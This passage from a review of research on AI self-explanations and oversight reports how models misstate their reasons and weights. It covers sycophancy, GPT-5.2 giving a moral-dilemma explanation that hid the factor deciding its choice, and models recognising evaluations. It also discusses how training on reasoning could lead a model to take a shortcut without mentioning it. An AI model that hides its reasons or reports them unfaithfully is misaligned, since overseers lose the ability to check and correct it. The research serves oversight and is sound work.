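and assumes that the speaker picks it with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where a higher α means that the speaker picks the best-scoring remark more reliably. The three parts are:

- U_inf, information: the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true number of stars.
- U_soc, kindness: the number of stars the listener will infer on average, on the assumption that a higher rating feels better.
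- U_pre, self-presentation: how clearly the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the friend is 80% sure of one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the friend is 30% sure and expects 2.2. "Terrible" therefore scores 0.98 higher on information (ln 0.8 − ln 0.3) and 1 lower on kindness (1.2 − 2.2). Leaving self-presentation aside, the speaker will favour "terrible" only if information has slightly more weight than kindness. As with the robot's routes, one remark only bounds the weights, but we can estimate them from many remarks about many cakes.

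Murthy and colleagues collected such choices from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the parameters that best explained them. Models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than those that did not, with φ higher by about 0.2. When told to make the listener feel good, models put less weight on information and more on self-presentation, and φ dropped sharply towards kindness. The weight on kindness itself stayed low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of the truth. On this account, the models chose remarks more to look kind than to make the listener feel better, a distinction that would be hard to draw from the remarks alone.

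The fitted weights are meaningful only if the formula is roughly right. Its average squared error on choices not used in the fitting was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters, so it captures part of how the models choose. But its three goals come from studies of people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe language models better.

### Asking a model for its weights

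Once researchers can measure how much weight a model gives each factor in its choices, they can ask the model to report those weights and compare its answers with the measurements. But the model may be guessing. Most people prefer a larger flat, so a model that says it prefers larger flats may be repeating common sense without knowing how it decides.

Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never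 included the weights.

Next, they had the models make new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices by logistic regression. The fitted weights correlated closely with the random ones (.84 and .87), so the training had worked. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Finally, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They did this in separate conversations so that the models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices.

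The correlation between reported and fitted weights was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the correlations were .10 and −.01, respectively.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The researchers also tested the models' reports about 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to infer.

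| Weights the model had to report | Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None (original models) | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights | Characters' choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights | Choices and correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own weights | Characters' choices | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own weights | Choices and correct reports | .71 | .70 |

The improvement in reporting the models' own weights matters most to an overseer, because nobody knows an ordinary model's correct weights in advance or can train it on them directly. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

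These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The result also doesn't show how the models managed it. They may have had some access to the process behind their choices, or the training on choices may have separately taught them to describe themselves in matching terms. Either would help an overseer in this test, but the second might fail for a priority the model acquired in some other way.

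A model's reported weights can correlate highly with its true weights and still seriously misstate a tradeoff. Suppose the true weights on three attributes are 10, 20 and 40, and the model reports 50, 60 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the third weight is actually four times the first, and the model reports it as only 1.6 times the first. An overseer who wants to know how much speed the agent will give up for safety needs accurate ratios, which correlation does not measure.

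### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also explain a tradeoff by naming the smallest change that would have reversed its choice. For example, it might say that it would have chosen route B if that route's collision figure had been below 0.2. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify such changes for their own decisions.

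Researchers gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as judging whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million based on its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They collected each model's answer for every combination of attributes in the test, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would be different, and checked its answer to the altered case in a new conversation.

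The models usually found a change that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to make a cheap house expensive, 46% of its answers were the largest house the test allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a house would obviously be expensive, so the answer gives almost no information about how the model weighs bedrooms against floor area.

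Asking for the smallest possible change produced the opposite error. In a task about predicting income from age and education, the share of changes that reversed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change that would reverse their answer in 15% of cases, up from 3% without that request. Giving models more time to reason did not clearly help.

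The two errors would affect the robot's overseer differently. "I would have taken B if it had no collisions at all" is true but leaves the tipping point anywhere between 0 and 0.5. "I would have taken B at 0.4 collisions" sounds more informative but is false, and an overseer who believed it would think the robot far more tolerant of collisions than it is. Mayne and colleagues found that such false answers were rarely due to the question's wording. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91% of the changes that had failed also failed under all 50 rephrasings.

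An overseer can find the model's tipping point without asking the model to identify it. A program can lower route B's collision figure step by step, ask the model to choose again each time, and record the figure at which its choice changes.

### Using an explanation to predict the next choice

A more forgiving test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model's explanation is that it chose the safer route because it gives more weight to avoiding collisions than to saving time, someone who reads this should predict its next route better than someone who saw only the choice.

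Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed:

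gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, they would remove a third of the errors.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. To test whether models have special information about themselves, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain dropped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For GPT-5 models, it was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with another model's. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could have supplied.

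Some explanations were also much worse than the average. About 7% of those from frontier models, and up to 15% of those from the smallest models, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, following that principle would again have meant continuing straight ahead, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

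The men died in both versions. These choices are consistent with a higher weight on women's lives, which the explanation left out, and they contradict the principle it gave. Overseers most need to find this kind of misprioritisation, and someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect it. The case may not be typical, but the explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

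### Training models to name what influenced them

Developers could try to train models to give more faithful explanations, but they have no ready set of correct explanations to train on, because the correct one depends on what influenced the particular model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built such a set from the models' own behaviour. They asked a model a question, inserted a word, and asked again. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the text is changed to "Jordan secretly stayed late" and the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, the word "secretly" has influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

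Each case has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether a word changed the model's answer and one for whether the model mentioned that word. The correlation between the two labels across many cases measures faithfulness. Suppose a word changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the model mentioned it in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then .6. A model that always mentions the word, or never does, scores zero. During training, the model earned a reward when it mentioned a word that changed its answer or left out one that did not.

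The correlation rose from near zero to .54 for Llama 3.1 8B and .40 for Qwen3 8B, both small models. The paper also reports improvements for hints about what a user believes, but it gives identical scores on those hints for two different training methods, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

Cheah and colleagues also taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of about .55. But when asked to explain their answers, they still failed to mention the words they could now identify as influential, and often wrote that these words had no effect.

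Training models to report one kind of influence faithfully hardly improved their reports of another. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only .18 on hints about a user's belief, and Qwen showed no transfer. The labels also came from the models as they were before training, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards the labels rather than from better disclosure.

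Yes-or-no labels are a further limitation for tradeoffs. Intrusions counted in route A's favour but did not decide the choice, so they would be labelled as having no influence, and a model would be rewarded for leaving them out. A model trained this way might reliably name the objective that decided a choice but never mention the others it weighed.

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes could also make its writing less honest. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could give the models an incentive to deceive. For instance, a model penalised for admitting to a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues instead reward a model when its explanation matches its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour sounds acceptable.

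### How far to rely on a model's reasons

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue against treating self-explanations as faithful. They say a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, as it changed Mixtral's price for an hour's wait. And because models tend to flatter users and make things up, they can write coherent justifications for wrong answers, which people often find persuasive.

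The experiments with random weights count against the first argument, at least in its strongest form. GPT-4o's reports matched preferences that it could not have guessed and that its training examples never stated. Self-explanations also helped predictors more than explanations by other models did. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations are only plausible guesswork, though neither proves that models observe their own workings. The other two arguments still stand, but an overseer can reduce the second problem by recording the decision before asking for the reason. The model may then defend a choice it can no longer change.

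Herrewijnen and colleagues are equally critical of the tests. A model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so a changed answer does not always mean that the changed detail mattered. It may also ignore the details in the question and answer from general knowledge. These objections apply to both favourable and unfavourable results. But randomness explains only part of the failures. In the prediction tests, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. An overseer who checks a single decision should still ask each version of the question several times, in several wordings, before concluding that the model's reason was false.

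Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to examine, and they warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. An overseer can therefore use the stated reason for a tradeoff to decide what to test. If a model attributes its choice of route A to collisions, the overseer should vary the collisions first, then the objectives missing from the explanation, since the driving dilemma shows that the deciding factor may be among them. Starting from the explanation saves time, but the evidence of how the model weighs its objectives comes from its choices.

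This approach assumes that the model makes the same choices in tests as it does in deployment. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised they were being evaluated. They also studied models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether a model that was trying to hide its reasons would give equally informative explanations.

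## Whether people can read an agent's priorities from an explanation

People can misread an accurate explanation of an agent's choice, or learn nothing from it. To measure how often this happens, researchers take agents whose rewards they know, show people explanations of what the agents do, and ask them what the agents prioritise. The main studies used small agents that play video games or drive simulated cars. Some found that explanations helped a good deal, while in others people scored no better than guessing.

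### Describing how an agent decides

In the earliest of these studies, from 2019, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken an AI course, and wrote a simple strategy game for them to watch. The agent controls a tank surrounded by other objects and has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

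One group got no explanation. A second saw reward bars, which chart the reward the agent expects from each action, split into six kinds such as damage to enemy forts. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects on screen that most affect the agent's forecasts. The fourth saw both.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four facts about it, such as that it tries to maximise its score. Only the group that saw both bars and maps clearly outscored the group with no explanation (p = .005; a difference this large would occur about once in 200 experiments if the displays had no effect). The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher on average than those who did not (p = .012). The same comparison for maps was less conclusive (p = .086).

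*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of the experiment, including one tradeoff in which the agent ignored enemy tanks that threatened its allies whenever it had another enemy to attack. In one such case, 77% of participants predicted its choice wrongly, many because they expected it to defend the ally. Participants who had seen reward bars predicted the agent's choices better in all three situations with an enemy tank.

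The agent also had a fault that participants could find. It never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option, yet its forecasts for attacking an enemy often included a large loss from damage to its own side. This happened because the agent learned with Sarsa, a rule whose forecasts include the effects of the random actions an agent takes in training. The share of random actions fell from 90% to 10% during training, but never to zero.

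Suppose, with invented figures, that hitting an ally costs 100 points and that a random action hits one half the time. If 10% of actions are random, the agent hits an ally on 5% of its moves and loses an average of 5 points a move. The agent discounted later rewards by 0.9 per step, so in a game that never ended, the moves after the current one would add up to a forecast loss of

0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.729 × 5 + … = 45 points.

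After training, the random actions stop and the true loss is close to zero, but the agent still forecasts 45.

Only eight participants noticed these exaggerated losses. All eight were among the roughly 60 people who had seen reward bars, so most of those with the bars missed the fault. Noticing the fault was also not enough to diagnose it. The study's highest-scoring description attributed the agent's behaviour to how heavily it weighted damage to allies. Each bar combines a weight with a forecast, so participants could not tell from the bars that the forecast was wrong. An overseer who reached the same conclusion would have lowered the weight and left the faulty forecast in place.

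The group that saw both displays, however, ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On three of the 14 decisions, it made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. People who saw reward bars reported more mental effort than those who saw only maps (p = .007). No group's predictions improved as the session went on.

The 2019 results suggested that people need reward bars and saliency maps together. Later work has supported the bars more than the maps. Huber and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment, adding saliency maps to a selection of an agent's important moments helped people no more than showing the moments alone.

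### Ranking an agent's objectives

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars without saliency maps in 2022, with 127 people for a driving simulation and 159 for Pacman. The agents in each setting had different rewards. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. For each pair of objectives, participants said which one they thought the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. With three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time.

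Everyone saw moments from each agent's runs. Some people saw moments picked at random, and others saw important ones, where the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than an alternative. Half the groups saw these moments as short videos, and the other half saw still images with reward bars. The bars significantly improved the rankings in both Pacman and the driving simulation, even though the people who saw them had no video. Among people without bars, seeing important moments helped in Pacman but not in the driving simulation.

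Accuracy was much lower when an agent had two objectives of similar importance.

| What participants saw | Driver with 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes | Pacman agent that slightly favoured ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |
| Ordinary moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Ordinary moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |

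By comparison, Huber and colleagues say that people shown reward bars typically score 60% of the maximum in this research. Six of the eight figures in the table are below a third, so participants were probably leaning towards a wrong answer, such as "indifferent", rather than guessing. It is uncertain whether participants with reward bars did better when shown important moments than ordinary ones, because the margins of error overlap.

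An overseer will often have to detect small differences like these, and even a correct ranking might not be enough. The delivery robot gives a collision a weight of 20, and an overseer might want 10. Collisions have the largest weight in both cases, so the overseer could rank the robot's objectives perfectly and still miss that the weight is twice what they want.

The Pacman results also call for some caution because of how the researchers decided which answers were correct. They studied each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games, since the points for each item were not enough to establish an agent's priorities. An agent may pursue a low-value item that is plentiful. Reward bars display Q-values, so people who saw them had the same kind of evidence that the researchers had used to determine the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited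 the task too well.

### Combining bars with simulated outcomes

In 2023, Amitai and colleagues used three of the same driving agents to test whether bars work better alongside videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In their first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people each saw three kinds, with a different agent for each. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

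| Display | Correct, first study | Satisfaction, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent's own choices | 31% | 5.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Simulated outcomes | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| Bars and simulated outcomes | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

In both studies, participants were significantly more accurate with the bars and simulated outcomes together than with either alone. The difference between bars and simulated outcomes was not significant. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a shorter report on the same approach, lists "indifferent" among the possible answers. If the longer version kept that option, people who saw only the agent's own choices did no better than guessing.

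Combining the bars and videos helped most with an agent whose two largest rewards were for keeping right and changing lanes. A car that moves into the right-hand lane earns both, so a video of that move cannot show which reward mattered more. The bars show the two rewards separately, and the videos show what each action leads to on the road.

Participants in both driving experiments ranked speed, lane changes and keeping right, but were not asked about crashes. Every agent had the same penalty for crashing, and the penalty had no bar of its own. The results therefore do not establish whether people can tell how an agent trades speed for safety.

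### Recognising an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The researchers trained four Ms. Pacman agents. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Every question showed one moment of a game with an explanation, and participants picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

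| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of reward for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

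Guessing would have scored 25%. Only the video was significantly better than guessing for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 41% for the agent that ate dots to 69% for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have inferred a goal from whatever the map highlighted, but a neural network may respond strongly to an object for a different reason than a person would assume.

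The reward forecast did poorly even though it showed numbers that the agent had learned to predict. It gave the total reward expected at each step but not what the reward was for. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95.

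| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Reward decomposition would split the same totals by kind: 3.52 from coins if the drone goes down, and 3.26 from treasure if it goes up. This shows what the drone would collect but not when. The forecast by step gives the timing without the kind of reward, so the 3.26 could come from a chest or a pile of coins. For the delivery robot, it might show a large penalty in the seventh minute without showing whether it was for a collision or an intrusion, so the overseer couldn't tell which objective the robot was sacrificing. The 2024 paper suggests combining the two methods so that each forecast includes both time and kind.

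In the Pacman survey, participants identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, and could recognise it because it was the only one with negative rewards. They were close to guessing for the other three. They could in principle have told those apart, but only by knowing how each goal produced its rewards and matching that to the pattern in the chart. For instance, the surviving agent earned half a point at every step, while the one that ate dots earned a point only when it reached a dot.

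These low scores may partly reflect the survey itself. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the survey had only four questions per method, and that they did not check whether participants were paying attention throughout. The agents also occasionally made moves that did not suit their goals.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants in Towers and colleagues' study were poor judges of how well they understood the agent. They rated their understanding about the same with the training video (3.56) as with the description of the agent's next action (3.50), but they were right 53.0% of the time with the video and 28.7% with the description. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last for how well participants felt they understood the agent.

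Confidence in individual answers was also misleading for most of the methods. People who saw the description of the next action were confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those confident answers were right. When they were very confident, accuracy fell to 21%. The video was an exception, with accuracy rising from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, excluding five answers from people who were very unconfident. An overseer's confidence may therefore indicate accuracy when the explanation is informative, but the overseer can't use it to judge whether the explanation is informative.

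The earlier studies had similar results. In Septon and colleagues' driving experiment, reward bars made people more accurate but no more confident or satisfied. In Pacman, people with bars were more accurate than those who watched videos of important moments, but about as satisfied. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, the least accurate group had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

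In Amitai and colleagues' second study, 57% of participants ranked simulated outcomes first among the three displays, although that display had the lowest accuracy. The combination had the highest accuracy, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. Everyone saw the combination after the other two displays, so fatigue may have lowered its ranking. Practice may also have raised accuracy with it, but the combination's accuracy was almost the same in the first study, which had no such ordering.

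Huber and colleagues found that an explanation can improve understanding while lowering satisfaction. People who saw altered game images from an older method identified the priorities of 1.18 out of three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw none. But they rated their satisfaction lower, at 3.20 out of 5 versus 3.77. The images contained visual errors and took effort to interpret.

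The effort of reading an explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. A short sentence about an agent's next action is easy to follow, and people can mistake following the sentence for understanding the agent. A chart beside two simulated futures is tiring to read and makes people aware of what they haven't worked out. Developers who choose explanations by user preference are therefore likely to discard some of the most useful ones. A better test is to show overseers agents with known weights and count how many agents' priorities they identify correctly.

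### Why some studies found more understanding than others

The results differ partly because participants answered different kinds of questions. Videos of an agent's behaviour gave the best results in Towers and colleagues' survey and the worst in Amitai and colleagues' first study. The agents in the survey had entirely different goals, so one that ran at ghosts looked different from one that ran away. Amitai and colleagues' three drivers all earned rewards for the same things, but in different amounts. A video can show that a car changes lanes often, but not whether it does so for its own sake or to reach the right-hand side. An overseer worried about misprioritisation is in the same position as the participants in Amitai and colleagues' study, because the overseer and the agent usually have the same objectives and only weight them differently.

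Scores also depend on how directly a display gives the answer. Reward bars name each objective and show its size, so people can rank the objectives partly by comparing bars. With an altered image, people have to work out why a change to the scene would alter the agent's choice. With a saliency map, they have to guess why an object matters. In similar Pacman tasks, Huber and colleagues report scores of 60% of the maximum for reward bars, about 50% for their own altered images and 37% for saliency maps. The tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

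The most direct way to explain an agent's priorities is to show people what its reward contains. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations and found that this one worked well however complicated the reward was, although rewards with more features still led to more work and poorer understanding. Among the less direct explanations, simplified versions of the reward worked best, and they also reduced the workload in complicated settings.

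Simplifying an explanation can also make an agent's priorities harder to read. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), people did worse at ranking what an agent valued as the explanation became more distorted, while more complex explanations increased their workload. The delivery robot has four weights, so its overseer can read them all. With forty, the explanation might have to group them, and the overseer could then miss a wrong weight inside a group.

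Even a complete list of weights covers only one of the things people mean by an agent's priorities. Nobody could have predicted from such a list that Septon and colleagues' Pacman agent would concentrate on normal pills. An overseer needs the weights to judge whether the agent has the right aims, and bars or videos to see which of those aims affect its decisions.

Finally, the results depend on which moments people see. Amitai and colleagues repeated their main study with randomly chosen moments. When the moments were informative, bars, simulated outcomes and the combination all helped, with no significant difference between them. When the moments were uninformative, people who saw bars or outcomes alone did worse than a coin toss, and only the combination helped. Towers and colleagues showed participants one moment per question, whereas people in the driving studies saw four or eight moments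 for each agent before answering. This difference may explain some of the low scores in the survey by Towers and colleagues.

Choosing moments with large gaps in Q-value, as Septon and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem because it skips close decisions, such as the delivery robot's choice between routes A and D. Close decisions are the most useful for exposing a wrong weight.

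## Whether explanations help people catch wrong priorities

Catching an agent's wrong priorities is harder than naming its main objective. An overseer has to compare the agent's priorities with the right ones, then reject a decision that may look reasonable. For example, an overseer whose collision weight is 10 should reject the delivery robot's route A in favour of route D, even though nothing about route A looks like a mistake.

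To test whether explanations help people catch wrong priorities, researchers need to know which of an agent's decisions are wrong, not just how often people overrule it. In the bachelor's thesis *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, Wu (2024) had 40 students supervise a simulated robot. Half were also told what would have had to be different for the robot to decide otherwise. That group overruled 1.6% of the robot's decisions on average, compared with 6% for the other group. The difference was not significant, and because the study did not measure which decisions were wrong, fewer objections could mean either better understanding or more missed mistakes.

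Some researchers plant wrong decisions for people to find. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a user study about travel plans that pairs each worthwhile tradeoff with a decoy. Both give up the same thing, but the decoy offers something in return that the traveller does not care about. Anyone who accepts both is responding to being offered something in return, not to the traveller's priorities.

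### Judging a robot's plan at given prices

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations on this task. They gave each participant a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusions, such as $1 for each second of travel, to use as their own priorities. Participants then saw a robot's proposed route on a map and had to decide whether it was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same prices in half of the scenarios and with different, randomly chosen priorities in the other half. The paper calls the plans in the second group misaligned.

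All participants saw the route's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw the robot's explanation, which compared the route with one to three alternatives that the planner had found by improving one objective at a time.

The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To check that participants understood the prices, the researchers had them work out the cost of each proposed route and answer one easy question. They excluded seven people who gave invalid answers. The other 99 made three judgements each, or 297 in total.

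Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also mistakenly describes this as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a person who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. Someone who is right 44% of the time cannot become 3.8 times as likely to be right, because that would be a probability of 167%.

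The probabilities can be calculated from the paper's statistical model, in which

log-odds of a correct judgement = 0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the plan is misaligned)

For a misaligned plan without explanations, the log-odds are −0.26, so the odds are e^(−0.26) = 0.77 and the probability is 0.77/1.77, or 44%. The table gives the results of this calculation for a typical participant and question. The researchers did not report these percentages.

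| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

On misaligned plans, explanations therefore made a correct judgement about 1.7 times as likely.

By the same figures, explanations made people more likely to approve aligned plans and less likely to approve misaligned ones. Without explanations, a typical participant would approve 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, so their approval is weak evidence that a plan is aligned. With explanations, they would approve 89% and 25%. The calculation assumes that explanations multiply the odds of a correct judgment equally for both kinds of plan, and Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant evidence against this.

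Explanations raised participants' confidence by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but confidence was practically the same for aligned and misaligned plans. An overseer who investigated only when they felt unsure would have missed many of the misaligned plans.

Even with explanations, a typical participant would approve one misaligned plan in four, and the study made the task easier than it would be in practice. The explanations were true, since the robot had no outdated map or missing objective. Participants also had exact prices, whereas few overseers could put a dollar value on a collision. And the planner had chosen alternatives that differed usefully from the proposed route. From the prices and each alternative's figures, participants could add up the costs and check whether any alternative was cheaper, so the benefit may have come mostly from the list of alternatives and not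 from the robot's stated reasons. Testing a group that saw the same list without the reasons would have settled this.

The planner chose the alternatives using the robot's own weights, so the list may also have left out the participant's best route, which could explain some of the remaining errors.

Half of the plans in the study were misaligned. A mostly reliable agent would produce such plans much less often, so its overseer would have less reason to keep checking.

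### Finding what to repair

After rejecting a plan, an overseer still has to find the cause of the problem. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people do this. Its 22 participants reviewed plans for four simulated rescue robots that shared seven tasks, such as clearing debris and rescuing people. A planner assigned the tasks using a specification of each robot's abilities and speed and each task's requirements. The researchers put five errors into the specification in four of the six scenarios. Participants could ask why a particular robot was not doing a particular task, and could then correct the specification.

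Half of the participants received explanations from CMAOE, the method by Zehtabi and colleagues that compares a plan with the one a user asked for. The other half used the new method, CE-MRS, which also shows the relevant abilities and requirements from the specification. The CE-MRS group corrected 63% of the errors and made an average of 1.3 unnecessary changes, while the CMAOE group corrected 30% and made 5.2. When a wrong entry in the specification made a participant's suggestion appear impossible, CMAOE had no second plan to compare and returned only an error message. CE-MRS showed the entries involved, so the participant had a chance to spot the wrong one.

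When participants judged whether the final specification was correct, they were right only 18% of the time with CE-MRS and 23% with CMAOE. At least one error remained in 75% of the CE-MRS scenarios and all of the CMAOE ones, so participants must often have approved a specification that was still wrong. An overseer could likewise fix one wrong weight and assume that the others were right.

The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how either compares with no explanation. Also, the planner's errors were in its facts, such as the delivery robot's old map, not in the weights it gave its objectives.

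Olson and colleagues (2021) also tested whether people could identify an agent that lacked information, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play the arcade game Space Invaders but hid one agent's own ship from it. The agents scored almost equally well. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and tried to identify the faulty one. The participants then studied images of situations in which each agent would have acted differently, and answered again.

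| Images shown | Identified the faulty agent from video | Identified it after seeing the images | Also identified the hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, close to the original scene | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames from other moments of play | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance. Real frames were accurate, but they often differed from the original scene in so many ways that participants could not tell which difference mattered. The generated images contained visual errors but differed less from it. This gives overseers another reason to prefer foils close to the agent's choice.

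Participants in this experiment knew that one of the two agents was faulty, which an overseer normally would not know. The result is also weak evidence about whether explanations help people catch wrong priorities, because the faulty agent had the right aim and lacked information. The same limit applies to Singh and colleagues' test of a coffee-making robot, whose failures came from unfamiliar surroundings.

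### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Another way to catch wrong weights is to check the reward function before training the agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that compares two rankings of the same examples of behaviour. A person ranks them by preference, and the reward function ranks them by return. For each pair of examples, the two rankings either agree or disagree about which is better:

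score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The score runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

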